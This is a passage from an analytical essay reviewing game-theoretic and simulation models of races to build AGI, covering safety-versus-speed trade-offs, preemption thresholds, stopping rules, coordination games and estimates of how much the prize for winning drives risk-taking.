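A likely reason is the effect behind Lee and Wilde's model, in which a firm that wins today gives up its chance of winning later. Extra resources bring the end of the race closer. If AGI is good for the firms on average, this makes being in the race more valuable, so a firm has less reason to end it by cutting corners. If AGI is bad for them on average, waiting becomes less attractive, so a firm has more reason to cut corners to win sooner.

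The model could explain why the heads of AI companies warn about catastrophe while building AGI as fast as they can. Another possible explanation is that each believes their own company is safer than its rivals, and so would want to win even if money didn't matter.

### Whether more rivals always make a race more dangerous

Polborn (2025), one of Bueno de Mesquita's co-authors, found in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* that adding rivals to a two-player race makes it safer. In the model, players decide how tightly to restrict a technology, for instance how much an AI system may do without supervision. Looser limits make the technology stronger, but beyond some unknown point they cause a catastrophe that hits everyone. All the players use their own versions, so the loosest limits anyone chooses determine the risk.

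Any player whose limits are tighter than the most reckless player's can loosen them a little and become stronger without adding danger, so all the players end up with the same limits. The player who values winning most sets those limits, because it has the most to gain from loosening them further. A single careful company would lose ground without making anybody safer. By contrast, in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms slow down when one rival convincingly commits to caution.

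Let V be the prize as a fraction of what a player would lose in a catastrophe, and let α measure how much a small advantage matters. In Polborn's worked example, where danger grows steadily as the limits loosen, the lowest risk of catastrophe that the players can sustain is

(n − 1)αV / [(n − 1)αV + n(n + V)]

Suppose the prize is worth a tenth of the loss. With α = 3, a player whose technology is 10 percent stronger than its only rival's wins 57 percent of the time. The risk of catastrophe is 6.7 percent with two players and 2.6 percent with ten. With α = 30, the same advantage wins 95 percent of the time, and the risk rises to 42 percent with two players and 21 percent with ten. There is always another stable outcome, in which every player is as reckless as possible, because a player who holds back alone cannot reduce the danger.

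More players make the race safer because a slight advantage is less likely to beat nine rivals than one, so each player gains less by loosening its safety limits. Each player's loss in a catastrophe stays almost the same because, as Polborn puts it, "dead is dead", however many others die. The argument requires that no player values the prize more than it fears the catastrophe. It also assumes that the players start out equally capable, whereas in Armstrong's model extra teams narrow the gap between the leading teams.

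The two-player result also depends on how dangers add up. If only the loosest limits count, as they do in that result, ten equally reckless players are no more dangerous than one. But if each company adds its own separate chance of an accident, the total risk can rise as companies join, even when every company is more careful. In Gan's simulations, which fixed the danger that each AI company creates at a given speed, adding companies could lead each one to put a smaller share of its computing power into research, but the total risk still went up.

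There may be few rivals in any case. Naudé and Dimitri (2018), in *The Race for an Artificial General Intelligence*, modelled a contest in which each team pays for its research whether or not it wins. Each team wants the best chance of winning, as long as it doesn't expect to lose money. Suppose the prize is worth 1, each unit of research costs 0.1, and one team is better at research. The stronger team can do six units before its expected profit falls to zero, and the weaker team could do only four if it were alone. The stronger team does all six, so the weaker one can't enter without expecting a loss.

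Weaker teams enter again when the stronger team cares about profit rather than victory. In the same example, a stronger team that maximises profit does only 1.5 units, and the weaker team enters and does 2.5. A company that cares far more about winning than about profit may therefore face fewer rivals than one that wants to make money.

Naudé and Dimitri think the small number of contestants is good for safety. Their own equations don't include precautions, so they rely on Armstrong's result about the number of contestants. A small number is less reassuring if it falls to two, which is Polborn's worst case. Naudé and Dimitri also found that a second prize makes teams invest more. A team has to do research to win that prize, whereas in Doraszelski's example from the previous section, the loser could copy the invention for free, and the prospect of a payment made it do less research.

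### When a risky race is the better one

Speed can be worth some risk. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) compares developers who take precautions with developers who skip them and work k times as fast, but who have a probability p of a setback that wipes out their gains. In the model, developers copy whichever behavior has the higher payoff.

Suppose the final prize is close and much larger than anything a developer can earn on the way. Two safe developers share it, so each gets half. Two reckless ones each get half of k(1 − p), because they finish sooner but may lose everything. All the developers are better off being safe if k(1 − p) is less than 1, or

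p > 1 − 1/k

But a reckless developer who meets a safe one takes the whole prize, unless a setback wipes out its gains, and the safe one gets nothing. If half of the others are safe and half are reckless, a safe developer gets a quarter of the prize on average, while a reckless one gets three quarters of k(1 − p). Caution therefore spreads only if 3k(1 − p) is less than 1, or

p > 1 − 1/(3k)

If skipping precautions makes developers 1.5 times as fast, the effect of a rule requiring precautions depends on the risk of disaster from skipping them. Below 33 percent, developers do better on average by taking the risk, and the rule makes them worse off. Between 33 and 78 percent, they skip precautions although they would all gain from caution, so the rule helps. Above 78 percent, they are careful without it. Han and colleagues conclude that regulating every race would do harm. When the prize is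 far away and developers earn most of their money along the way, cautious developers do much better, though some risk-taking can still be worthwhile.

They measure welfare by the developers' average payoff. In the main version the reckless developer bears the whole setback, and in an extension the other racers share it, but neither version includes harm to the public. The result is therefore a good argument against heavy rules for, say, a new translation program that might fail and bankrupt its maker, but a much weaker argument about AGI, which could kill people who never entered the race.

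### Does safety really slow a company down?

Armstrong, Bueno de Mesquita, Polborn and Han all assume that caution puts a competitor at a disadvantage in the race. In the online discussion *AI arms race*, one reader of Armstrong's paper replied that AI systems may have to be safe in at least some respects to work in the real world.

Armstrong's model can take account of this. Suppose that safety work improves a team's system enough to make up for half the speed it loses. The team's score is then c − s/2, and a rival has to give up twice as much safety as before to overtake the leader, so the leader can keep twice as much. With e = 1 and μ = 0.5, the risk of disaster falls from 83 to 67 percent for two rivals, and from 92 to 83 percent for five. The danger from the race disappears only if the improvement makes up for all the lost speed.

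The high figures also come from Armstrong's assumption that a team which takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster. Suppose instead that the work companies do for their customers already makes AGI 90 percent safe, and that further precautions could remove the remaining risk. With e = 1 and two rivals, the rivals still give up about five sixths of the further precautions, but the risk of disaster is about 8 percent instead of 83. The formula is therefore better evidence about whether competition raises or lowers safety than about how likely a disaster is.

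Companies have a reason to do profitable safety work with or without a race, so the conflict between safety and speed is over precautions that no customer pays for. A company that spends an extra month testing whether its model would deceive its developers, and finds that it wouldn't, has lost a month and has almost the same product. Such a test mostly benefits people outside the company. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe work by Stafford and co-authors in which investments in safety and progress complement each other, yet teams still have to choose between safety and performance.

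In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) pointed out that a company can do more safety research without slowing its capability research if it takes the computing power from its customers. In his simulation, shifting a lot of computing power this way at the start cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is smaller to begin with. Each new capability still arrives on the same date. The best rule he tested that also slowed capability research lowered the chance of catastrophe by less than one additional percentage point.

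One objection is that customers pay for the next round of research, so a company that serves fewer of them could earn less and fall behind later, even if its research doesn't slow down at first. Gan's plan has a regulator who limits how much service customers lose, but a company acting alone would also have to worry about customers leaving for its rivals.

*The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that industry insiders said the race may be impossible to reconcile with safety. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. These are opinions, not measurements, but companies that believe caution will lose them the lead have the incentive in Armstrong's model to give up safety, even if they overestimate how much caution would set them back.

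### Several winners and unequal losses

AI companies usually share a market rather than compete for all of it. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each release a product now or test it first. The first to release gets a larger share of the market, but not all of it. An unsafe product harms society, and its maker pays for only part of the harm and can withdraw the product afterwards.

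Choi and colleagues found that both firms may release too early, especially if being first brings a large advantage or if their systems have similar flaws. When the flaws are similar, it is more likely that both products would have been safe, in which case a firm that waited gave up market share for nothing.

But the firms can also be too slow. Each may wait for the other to release first, to learn whether the technology is safe. As the probability that the technology is unsafe rises, the problem changes from releasing too early to waiting too long, until the risk is so high that neither firm would release early even if they cooperated. Waiting to learn from a rival's release makes sense only if everyone survives that release, so the result fits a faulty chatbot better than an AGI that could kill everyone on its first release.

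A company that loses the race may still cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues modeled safety as depending on both the winner's and the loser's precautions, the danger grew with the loser's influence on safety.

Rivals may not suffer equally from a disaster. In Armstrong's model, a disaster leaves every team with nothing, but a company's owners might escape much of the harm if it fell mainly on strangers. Suppose a disaster left them with a quarter of the value of winning. A company with an enmity of 0.5 would then behave as if its enmity were 0.67. With two such companies and μ = 0.5, the risk of disaster would rise from 67 to 75 percent.

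Even people who expect to share the harm can misjudge how likely it is. Polborn recounts that Arthur Compton, a leader of the American atomic bomb project, feared that a bomb might set fire to the atmosphere or the oceans. He would go ahead only if the chance of vaporising the earth was no more than about three in a million, and calculations put it slightly below that. Polborn doubts that anyone could have known the figure so exactly, because the calculation depended on the physics behind it being right. The first American test of a new type of hydrogen bomb was later two and a half times as powerful as its designers had calculated, because they had wrongly thought that one ingredient, a form of lithium, would hardly react.

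## Models in which rivals decide when to stop

In the models of the previous section, rivals mostly choose how careful to be. A company about to finish a dangerous system must also decide whether to go ahead now or wait. Two recent models of this decision lead to different conclusions about whether fear of a shared disaster makes rivals wait.

### A loss that drops out of the comparison

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the finance researcher David Tan considers two rivals, such as the United States and China, that could each deploy an AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I, and the race is over. With probability q the AGI is safe and produces a prize V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise a catastrophe costs each side D. On average, therefore,

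leader's payoff = (1 − S)qV − (1 − q)D − I

follower's payoff = SqV − (1 − q)D

Each side compares the two. The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it cancels. Leading is better than following when (1 − 2S)qV is greater than I, which means when the prize is above the *preemption threshold*:

V = I / ((1 − 2S)q)

D doesn't appear in this formula. It does appear in the leader's break-even point, where the leader's payoff is zero:

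V = (I + (1 − q)D) / ((1 − S)q)

A planner who adds the two payoffs together counts D twice and doesn't care how the sides split the prize, so she would deploy only above

V = (I + 2(1 − q)D) / q

If I = 1, q = 0.8, D = 10 and S = 0, rivals deploy once the prize reaches 1.25, although the leader breaks even only at 3.75 and society only at 6.25. With a prize of 2, for example, the leader expects 1.6 from the prize, minus 2 for the risk of catastrophe and 1 for the cost of deployment, or −1.4 in total. The follower expects −2. Each side would therefore rather lead, even though leading leaves it worse off than if nobody had built AGI.

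Tan calls the range between 1.25 and 3.75 the "suicide region". If D rises to 100, the preemption threshold stays at 1.25, but the leader's break-even point rises to 26.25 and society's to 51.25. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range of prizes for which rivals deploy at an expected loss.

The probability of catastrophe still matters a little, because a catastrophe also destroys the prize. If q falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the preemption threshold rises from 1.25 to 2. Tan predicts that a "warning shot", a frightening accident short of catastrophe, would do little to slow the race. His formula supports this if the accident makes people think a catastrophe would be worse than they had believed. If it makes them think a catastrophe is more likely, it would delay deployment slightly.

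Nuclear deterrence works differently in Tan's account. A country that holds back from a first strike survives as long as its enemy also holds back, so it compares striking with a payoff of 0 instead of −2. With the same numbers, it would strike only for a prize above 3.75, and the threshold would rise with D.

### What holding back can change

Tan assumes that a player who waits has no effect on the likelihood of catastrophe. This is true if the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system at the same moment anyway. But suppose that the rival deploys only with probability h if the first side holds back, and that otherwise nobody deploys. With S = 0, deployment is then worthwhile only when the prize is above

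(I + (1 − h)(1 − q)D) / q

When h is 1, this is the preemption threshold, and when h is 0, it is the leader's break-even point. If h is 0.9, the threshold is 1.5 when D is 10, barely above Tan's 1.25, but 3.75 when D is 100. If the catastrophe is large enough, even a one-in-ten chance that the rival will also hold back gives each side a strong reason to wait.

Holding back could also give the rival time to make its system safer. In Tan's model, safety improves with research time, quickly at first and then more slowly. If reaching q = 0.8 took five years, reaching 0.85 would take almost eleven more months. If the rival took those extra months because it no longer felt hurried, the first side would deploy only for a prize above 1.875 when D is 10, or 7.5 when D is 100.

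In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may make sense against an opponent who is certain to race. They find such certainty implausible and think a country can influence its opponent through cooperation or deterrence. Tan replies in effect that his model describes a race already under way, in which a rival accelerates by default.

The number of rivals strongly affects h. Suppose six companies are almost level, one holds back, and each of the others would independently follow with a probability of 50 percent. The chance that all five follow is only about 3 percent, so h is about 0.97. A government that could bind all of its own companies and had one foreign rival might reasonably use a much lower h.

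Tan expects that if inspectors could confirm that a rival was years away from AGI, the leader would stop worrying about the rival deploying first and wait until deployment was worth the risk. Near the end of the race, however, the same inspections could make both sides rush, because a side that learned it was about to lose might deploy an unfinished system. He therefore suggests combining monitoring with liability for the leader and a share of the prize for the follower, both of which reduce the advantage of deploying first.

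### Builders who think they are safer

So far both sides have agreed on q. If a company believes that its own AGI would be safer than its rival's, following looks more dangerous than leading, and D no longer cancels. With S = 0, the company deploys once the prize is above

(I − (q − q′)D) / q

where q is its estimate of its own chance of safety and q′ its estimate of the rival's. With q = 0.8, q′ = 0.75 and D = 10, the threshold falls from 1.25 to 0.625. If q′ is 0.7, the threshold is zero, so the company would deploy an AGI that earned it nothing, simply to stop its rival from going first.

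Fear of catastrophe now speeds up the race. If D is 20, a difference of five percentage points is enough to lower the threshold to zero. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and cites Elon Musk's founding of the AI company xAI as an example of this reasoning. A warning shot could even hasten deployment, since a company that thinks it is safer than its rivals would have more reason to deploy first.

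The reasoning is sound if the company is right about its rival and the rival is about to deploy. But two companies can each believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong. The company that most overestimates its own safety has the lowest threshold, so it is likely to go first. A system can also be safer than a rival's and still be dangerous. In the example with q′ = 0.7, the company that deploys first to preempt its rival still has a 20 percent chance of causing the catastrophe.

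### Stopping when the danger outgrows the profit

Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that already earn money from a technology and can keep developing it or stop for good. Progress raises a firm's profits and lowers its rival's. As long as either firm keeps developing, there is some risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Once both stop, that risk disappears, and they can keep earning from what they have already built.

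Suppose a firm earns $10 billion a year and could earn it forever. At a discount rate of 5 percent, those profits are worth $200 billion today. If another year of development would raise profits by 10 percent, the firm gains about $20 billion. If that year also carries a 6 percent risk of disaster, the firm loses about $12 billion on average, so it goes on. It stops when the catastrophe rate, λ, has caught up with the proportional gain in profit, g:

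λ ≥ g

The firm calculates g as if its rival were not developing. But while both are developing, the rival takes back the customers that the firm hoped to win. Fudenberg and Koh describe the firms as persistently too optimistic about what they will gain.

If the firms can see each other perfectly, they still stop at a definite point. Once λ has caught up with g, a firm that stops knows that its rival will notice immediately and stop too, because further progress no longer justifies the risk for a firm left alone in the race. Each firm can therefore end the danger by stopping, and prefers to do so. They can't agree to stop very early, because if one stopped, the other would still profit from continuing. Fudenberg and Koh prove that the more advanced firm always goes at least as far as a monopolist would.

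To see what competition adds, suppose that a year of progress raises a firm's profits by 5 percent through better products and, in an even race, by about another 5 percent through customers taken from its rival. The risk of catastrophe starts at 1 percent a year and rises by about half each year. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas imply that the leading firm stops after 5.4 to 5.8 years, when the total risk of catastrophe has reached 17 to 20 percent. If the two firms acted as one, they would ignore the customers they took from each other and stop after four years, with a total risk of just under 10 percent.

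These firms stop partly because a disaster would destroy their own future profits. They don't count harm to the public, so even stopping at the four-year limit could be far too late for everyone else.

The rule also assumes that profits rise smoothly. If another year of work would multiply a firm's profits by ten, the firm would gain on average by continuing at any risk of disaster below 90 percent. A company that expects a sudden windfall from AGI might therefore build it before reaching its stopping point.

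### When a rival finds out too late

The firms stop in this way because each expects the other to respond. Fudenberg and Koh next suppose that a firm learns of its rival's decision only after a random delay. Until the rival learns that a firm has stopped, it keeps advancing and takes that firm's customers, and the danger continues.

In their numerical example, a year of progress raises a firm's profits at a rate of 50 percent, and a year of its rival's progress reduces them at a rate of 25 percent. The discount rate is 10 percent, and disaster arrives after one year on average if development continues. For a firm that now earns 1 a year, stopping together is worth 10, while racing until disaster is worth about 1.2. Stopping alone is worth 0.7 if the rival never finds out, but about 4.7 if it finds out after a year on average.

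Stopping alone is better than racing forever only if news travels fast enough. With b as the rate at which a rival's progress reduces a firm's profits, the chance per year that the rival finds out must be above

rg / (λ − g + b)

In the example this is 1/15, so the average delay must be shorter than 15 years. If it is longer, endless racing sustains itself because each firm is right to continue while the other does, and disaster eventually becomes certain. The firms could still stop together if each expected the other to stop, but neither could start the process alone.

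Fifteen years is a long time for a company to hide that it has stopped improving its products. With a much lower catastrophe rate of 12 percent a year, a profit gain of 10 percent and a loss of 5 percent from a rival's progress, the limit is still seven years. In both examples, a delay in learning that a rival has stopped seems unlikely on its own to keep two reasonable firms racing forever.

Stopping is easier when the technology is more dangerous, because λ is in the denominator. Doubling λ in the 15-year example extends the tolerable delay to 35 years. In Tan's model, by contrast, a larger D doesn't change when a company deploys, unless the company thinks itself safer, in which case it deploys earlier.

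Even when news travels fast enough to rule out an endless race, each firm would prefer to stop second, because it would gain a small lead before it learned that its rival had stopped. Both therefore go somewhat too far. Faster news makes that lead smaller, so the firms give up waiting sooner.

### How much trust is enough

Even with good information, a company may suspect that its rival would never stop, whatever anyone else did. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy" and ask how confident a company must be that its rival is rational. In their example with an average delay of two years, the required levels of confidence are surprisingly low.

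If each firm puts the chance that its rival is rational below about 9 percent, neither ever stops. Between 9 and 17 percent, both could stop together, but they could also race forever because neither would stop first. Above 17 percent, stopping first becomes worthwhile if the rival seems too likely to keep racing. At 50 percent, the chance that two rational firms would race forever is at most about 4 percent.

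The required trust is low because the danger is so great that a firm has little to lose by stopping. With the catastrophe rate of 12 percent and the other milder figures above, a firm would need to be about 53 percent sure that its rival is not crazy before any outcome other than endless racing became possible. A firm that really is crazy continues until disaster, even if its rival trusts it. If each firm has a 50 percent chance of being crazy, there is a 75 percent chance that at least one of them is.

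A modest improvement in monitoring can break an agreement to stop that would have survived under worse monitoring. Suppose each firm thinks there is an 8 percent chance that its rival is rational. If news of a stop takes more than about 28 months to arrive on average, the two firms can still stop together on an agreed date. If it takes between 7 and 28 months, they can't, because each would rather keep going until it has confirmed that the other has stopped, and so neither stops. Below 7 months, the news arrives quickly enough that stopping first is worthwhile again.

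### Prisoner's dilemma or coordination game

Arguments about AI races often depend on which of two simple games the race resembles. In a *prisoner's dilemma*, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a *coordination game*, each side prefers to stop if the other stops and to race if the other races, so an agreement to stop can last without penalties for breaking it, as long as each side believes the other will keep it.

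In the RAND report *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) show how a race can be either one. Two countries each choose between normal and accelerated development. If either accelerates, each country loses D on average. Suppose the first to build AGI gets 100 and the other gets 20, and a country that develops at normal speed while its rival accelerates has a 30 percent chance of being first.

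If neither accelerates, each expects 60. A country that accelerates alone expects 76 minus D, so it is tempted only if D is below 16. In general, with x as the cautious country's chance of being first, the race is a prisoner's dilemma if

(0.5 − x)(1 − S)V > D

and a coordination game if the left side is smaller. But once the rival has accelerated, D no longer affects the choice. Accelerating too gives 60 − D, and staying cautious gives 44 − D. This is the same cancellation as in Tan's model, and it happens only on the side of the table where the rival races.

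The table sets out Tan's own numbers in the same way. It shows one side's expected payoff when the prize is 2, assuming each side is equally likely to be first if both try to deploy.

| | Rival holds back | Rival deploys |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold back | 0 | −2 |
| Deploy | −1.4 | −1.7 |

This is a coordination game in which each side does better by matching its rival, whether the rival holds back or deploys. At any one moment, the same payoffs therefore allow either a race or mutual restraint. This holds for prizes between 1.25 and 3.75, which is the whole of the suicide region. Between 3.75 and 6.25 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and above 6.25 both sides are better off with AGI than without it.

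*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* (2026), a post by a philosophy teacher, leads to a similar condition. If neither side builds a superintelligence, both get nothing. If one builds it, that side gains V if the system is safe, its rival loses the same amount, and both lose D if it isn't. Mutual restraint can last if the chance of catastrophe is above

V / (V + D)

If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, deterrence works only when the chance of catastrophe is above 10 percent. If it is 99 times as bad, the chance needs to be above 1 percent. The post replies to Hunter Ash, who had argued that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. That figure is right only for someone who thinks a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. One reader objected that V, the value of winning, could be very large for a leader who hoped that superintelligence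 would save them from ageing and death.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) adds a third possibility, in which a country holds back even if its rival races. In the paper's model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing carries none but lowers a country's chance of winning. The 15 percent is a rough estimate based on surveys of researchers.

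By their formulas, two equal rivals in a winner-take-all race will race if a catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9 times, they are in a coordination game, where each does best by matching the other. Above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does. Pausing can be the better choice even against a rival that races, because a country that pauses still wins 18 percent of the time, and nobody faces a catastrophe when it does. That lowers the total risk from 15 to about 12 percent, so D doesn't cancel when a country compares racing with pausing. The word "pause" is a little misleading, since a country that had really stopped wouldn't win at all.

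Unequal rivals may behave differently. If one country would win 90 percent of the time when both were equally careful, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races. The leader has less need to take risks, while the laggard has little chance of winning without them. A treaty would then have to offer the laggard something, because it would keep racing even if the leader promised restraint.

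Two other papers also conclude that large enough dangers can favour cooperation. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, racing towards it risks war and loss of control, so rational states should prefer to cooperate if they can trust each other. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other, then adds the accumulated risks of misuse and loss of control, which could create conditions for cooperation.

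### The assumptions behind the disagreement

The models differ mainly in what they assume a rival would do if one side held back. Tan takes the rival's deployment as given. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms respond to each other, and Abraham and colleagues' model starts before either country has chosen to accelerate. A shared loss doesn't affect the choice if the rival's behavior is fixed and a careful player can't win, but if restraint can change what the rival does, a larger loss makes restraint more attractive.

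Tan's conclusion can hold even if neither rival is certain to deploy today, as long as both expect the prize to keep growing. In the example, each side will want to deploy once the prize passes 3.75, even if the other would hold back forever. Each therefore wants to deploy just before the other, at 3.74, then at 3.73, and so on down to 1.25, much as Barzel's farmers settled their land earlier and earlier. The argument requires a prize size at which deploying is worthwhile even if the other side never does. If D is 100, that size is 26.25, and two sides who were sure the prize would never get that large would have no reason to start trying to deploy before each other.

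Safety research can create such a point. With D still at 100, raising q from 0.8 to 0.95 lowers the leader's break-even from 26.25 to about 6.3. If both sides expect this within a few years, each has a reason to deploy before the other, and therefore before the research is finished. An agreement to wait until AGI was safe would also have to settle who could deploy it then.

The models also differ over whether stopping ends the danger. When Fudenberg and Koh suppose instead that systems already built remain dangerous, a firm compares its profit gain with

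(yearly rise in λ) / (r + λ)

Suppose λ is 10 percent, r is 5 percent, and another year of development would permanently raise λ by one percentage point. The firm stops if its profit gain is below 6.7 percent. If λ is already 20 percent, it stops only if the gain is below 4 percent. A firm already in serious danger has less of a future to protect, so a higher current risk prolongs the race. A risk that is high but no longer rising doesn't stop the race.

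In a version of the RAND model with many rounds, countries earn something from ordinary AI until AGI arrives. They would find it easier to keep an agreement while AGI was still far away. In the earlier example with D = 10, a country gains 6 on average by accelerating alone. With a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in each round, caution can last if it earns a country at least 0.7 more per round than accelerating alone. With a 50 percent chance, it must earn at least 6 more.

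All of these routes to cooperation depend on finding out what a rival is doing in time to respond. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the philosophy teacher's post, thinks that a country could break an agreement too easily and quickly for any treaty to be stable. Ash points out that a country can build nuclear weapons without using them, but those who fear AGI think that building it and "firing" it are the same act. If he is right, detecting a rival's finished system would be too late, and inspectors would have to detect the work that leads up to it.

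## Estimates of how much of the race the prize causes

Companies could hurry towards AGI even if there were no prize for being first, because each would still want its profits sooner and would still ignore some of the danger it creates for others. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan uses a simulation of three companies to separate the effects of these motives from the effect of competing for the prize.

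### How the simulation works

The companies race to build AI that surpasses human scientists. At full speed, each puts half of its computing power into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and the rest into serving customers. A company that slows down uses the computing power it saves to serve customers.

Total computing power doubles every six months, whatever the companies do. Progress also speeds up because better AI helps with the research. At full speed, a company takes about 15 months to get halfway and only three more to finish. If it halves its capability share from 50 to 25 percent, it finishes only four months later, after 22 months instead of 18, partly because it reaches the later stages with more computing power.

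The catastrophe rate has two sources. Running a dangerous model adds risk every month, and training a stronger one adds risk with every step, because nobody yet knows how the new model will behave. Both risks grow with capability, so three quarters of the danger at full speed comes in the last three months. A year of safety research reduces both, making every later model about 64 percent less dangerous. A company that waits spends more months running risky models but knows more about safety when it builds the next one. If the research didn't help, waiting would only prolong the exposure, and nobody in the simulation would want to slow down.

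A catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stand to gain. Otherwise each company keeps a business worth B, and one of them also wins the prize, V. If a company arrives at time T and has a probability p of winning, its expected payoff is

(chance that nobody causes a catastrophe) × e^(−rT) × (pV + B)

Gan sets V at three times B, so the prize is half of what the three companies together could gain. A company that arrives a year before two rivals who arrive at the same time has a 55 percent chance of winning, compared with 33 percent if all three arrive together.

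### The price of one more month

When all three companies race at full speed, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent. If all three took a month longer, their chance of survival would rise from 25 to about 27 percent, a proportional gain of about 8.3 percent. If only one company took the extra month, it would reduce only its own third of the danger, so the proportional gain would be about 2.75 percent.

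Waiting alone also reduces the company's expected reward by 2.75 percent. It loses 0.25 percent because the reward comes a month later and 2.5 percent because its chance of winning falls from 33.3 to 31.7 percent. The gain and the loss are equal, so the company has no reason to slow down.

Let M be the proportional gain in survival if every company waits one more month. A racing company accepts the month only if

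M ≥ r + (n − 1)r + κ(n − 1)V / (V + nB)

where r is the monthly discount rate and κ measures how much an earlier arrival improves the odds of winning. The r on its own is the cost of getting the reward later. The term (n − 1)r is there because a company that waits makes its rivals safer too, but gets nothing for doing so. The last term is the contest for the prize. In Gan's main case the three parts are 0.25, 0.5 and 7.5 percent.

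Under coordination, one rule sets the same speed for every company. Waiting together doesn't change any company's odds of winning, and together they count the whole reduction in danger. They accept another month of delay whenever M is at least r, which is 0.25 percent, about a thirty-third of what a racing company requires. As they slow down, growing safety knowledge leaves less danger to remove, so M falls until another month isn't worth it.

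More rivals make each company less willing to wait. With V and B unchanged, two companies take 28 months and run a 53 percent risk of catastrophe, while four put everything they can into capability research, take 15 months and run an 81 percent risk. Gan holds the total danger at a given speed constant as companies join, so the increase in risk comes only from their incentives.

### Why the contest's share can be 91, 39 or 65 percent

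The table shows the results of the three-company simulation with and without each motive. "No contest" means that a lottery awards the prize, regardless of who arrives first.

| | Gain in survival needed to accept another month | Time taken | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Racing for the prize | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each company counts all the danger its research adds | 2.75% | 37 months | 33% |
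| No contest | 0.75% | 55 months | 12% |
| Coordination | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |

Coordination lowers the risk by 69 percentage points. Removing only the contest lowers it by 63 points, or 91 percent of that reduction. If each company first has to count all the danger its own research adds, the risk falls to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it by only another 27 points, or 39 percent of the 69-point reduction. The contest's share averages 65 percent across the two orders.

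The order matters because the two motives multiply each other, much as length and width do in a field's area, so neither has a fixed share of the total. A company that waits alone gives up 2.75 percent of its reward, mostly because of the contest, and gets only a third of the safety that a common delay would bring. Waiting is therefore worthwhile only if the safety from a month's common delay is worth at least three times as much, or 8.25 percent of the reward.

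Both figures are still useful in practice. The 91 percent is the effect of removing the contest if companies kept ignoring the danger to their rivals. The 39 percent is the additional effect of removing it if something else, such as liability for damage, had already made them take that danger into account.

### The danger that the estimate assumes

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent risk from *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The group gave the numbers "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about them. Gan also assumed that racing companies put half of their computing power into capability research. He then chose κ so that no company would gain by changing that share.

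Gan's method therefore treats whatever speed the other two motives can't explain as an effect of the prize. Companies might also hurry because they think they are safer than their rivals, because they fear a foreign government, or because they think the danger is small. The method would count these as effects of the prize too.

The estimate depends heavily on the assumed danger. When Gan reran the simulation with a 25 percent risk at full speed, a month of common delay was worth only 1.7 percent. Discounting and the danger to others account for 0.75 percent, so the contest has to account for only about 1 percent instead of 7.5. A year's head start would then multiply a company's odds against a rival by about 1.1, compared with 2.5 in the main case. Coordination lowers the risk by only 21 points in this rerun. The contest accounts for 69 percent of that reduction if Gan removes it first and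 20 percent if he removes it second, for an average of 44 percent.

If the risk is below about 12 percent, discounting and indifference to others' danger would be enough to make companies go faster than Gan assumed, so the contest would explain none of their speed. Surveys that he cites found median estimates of 5 to 10 percent among AI researchers. But the researchers weren't asked to assume development at full speed, which would probably raise their estimates. Gan regards 25 percent as a cautious figure for a similar reason.

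Two people could therefore watch the same companies and disagree about how much the prize drives them only because they disagree about the danger. The companies' behavior depends on how much danger they believe there is. If their leaders think the risk is 25 percent and it is really 75 percent, a fairly weak contest could explain their speed, and much of the problem would come from their optimism.

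Other inputs matter less. With κ fixed, removing the contest first closes 91 or 92 percent of the gap whether the period at full speed lasts 9 months or 36. It also closes about 90 percent whether racing companies put a quarter or three quarters of their computing power into research, but this second check is weak evidence because Gan adjusts κ each time to fit the new speed.

The 69 months of coordination also depend on generous assumptions. The companies put only 0.06 percent of their computing power into capability research, and they finish only because their computing power grows almost 3,000-fold in the meantime. Companies whose products had nearly stopped improving might struggle to pay for that growth.

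Coordination doesn't account for what customers lose by waiting, so 69 months may also be too slow for society. A planner who thought society lost 0.75 percent of AGI's value with each month of delay would choose 55 months and accept a 12 percent risk, even with no race. If she put the loss at 2.75 percent a month, which is very high, she would choose 37 months and a 33 percent risk.

### Smaller and larger prizes

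Gan also changed the size of the prize while keeping κ fixed. If V equals B, the prize is a quarter of what the companies stand to gain instead of half. They take 29 months, and the risk falls from 75 to 49 percent. If V is nine times B, the prize is three quarters of the total. The companies take 15 months, and the risk rises to 81 percent. It doesn't rise further because they have already put all the computing power they can into capability research.

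Cutting the winner's prize (V) by two thirds gives the 49 percent, and so does leaving the prize alone and tripling the value of the business that every company keeps (B). Only the ratio of V to B matters in Gan's equations, so a huge prize need not cause a fast race if the losers also keep a very valuable business.

### If everything were ten times larger

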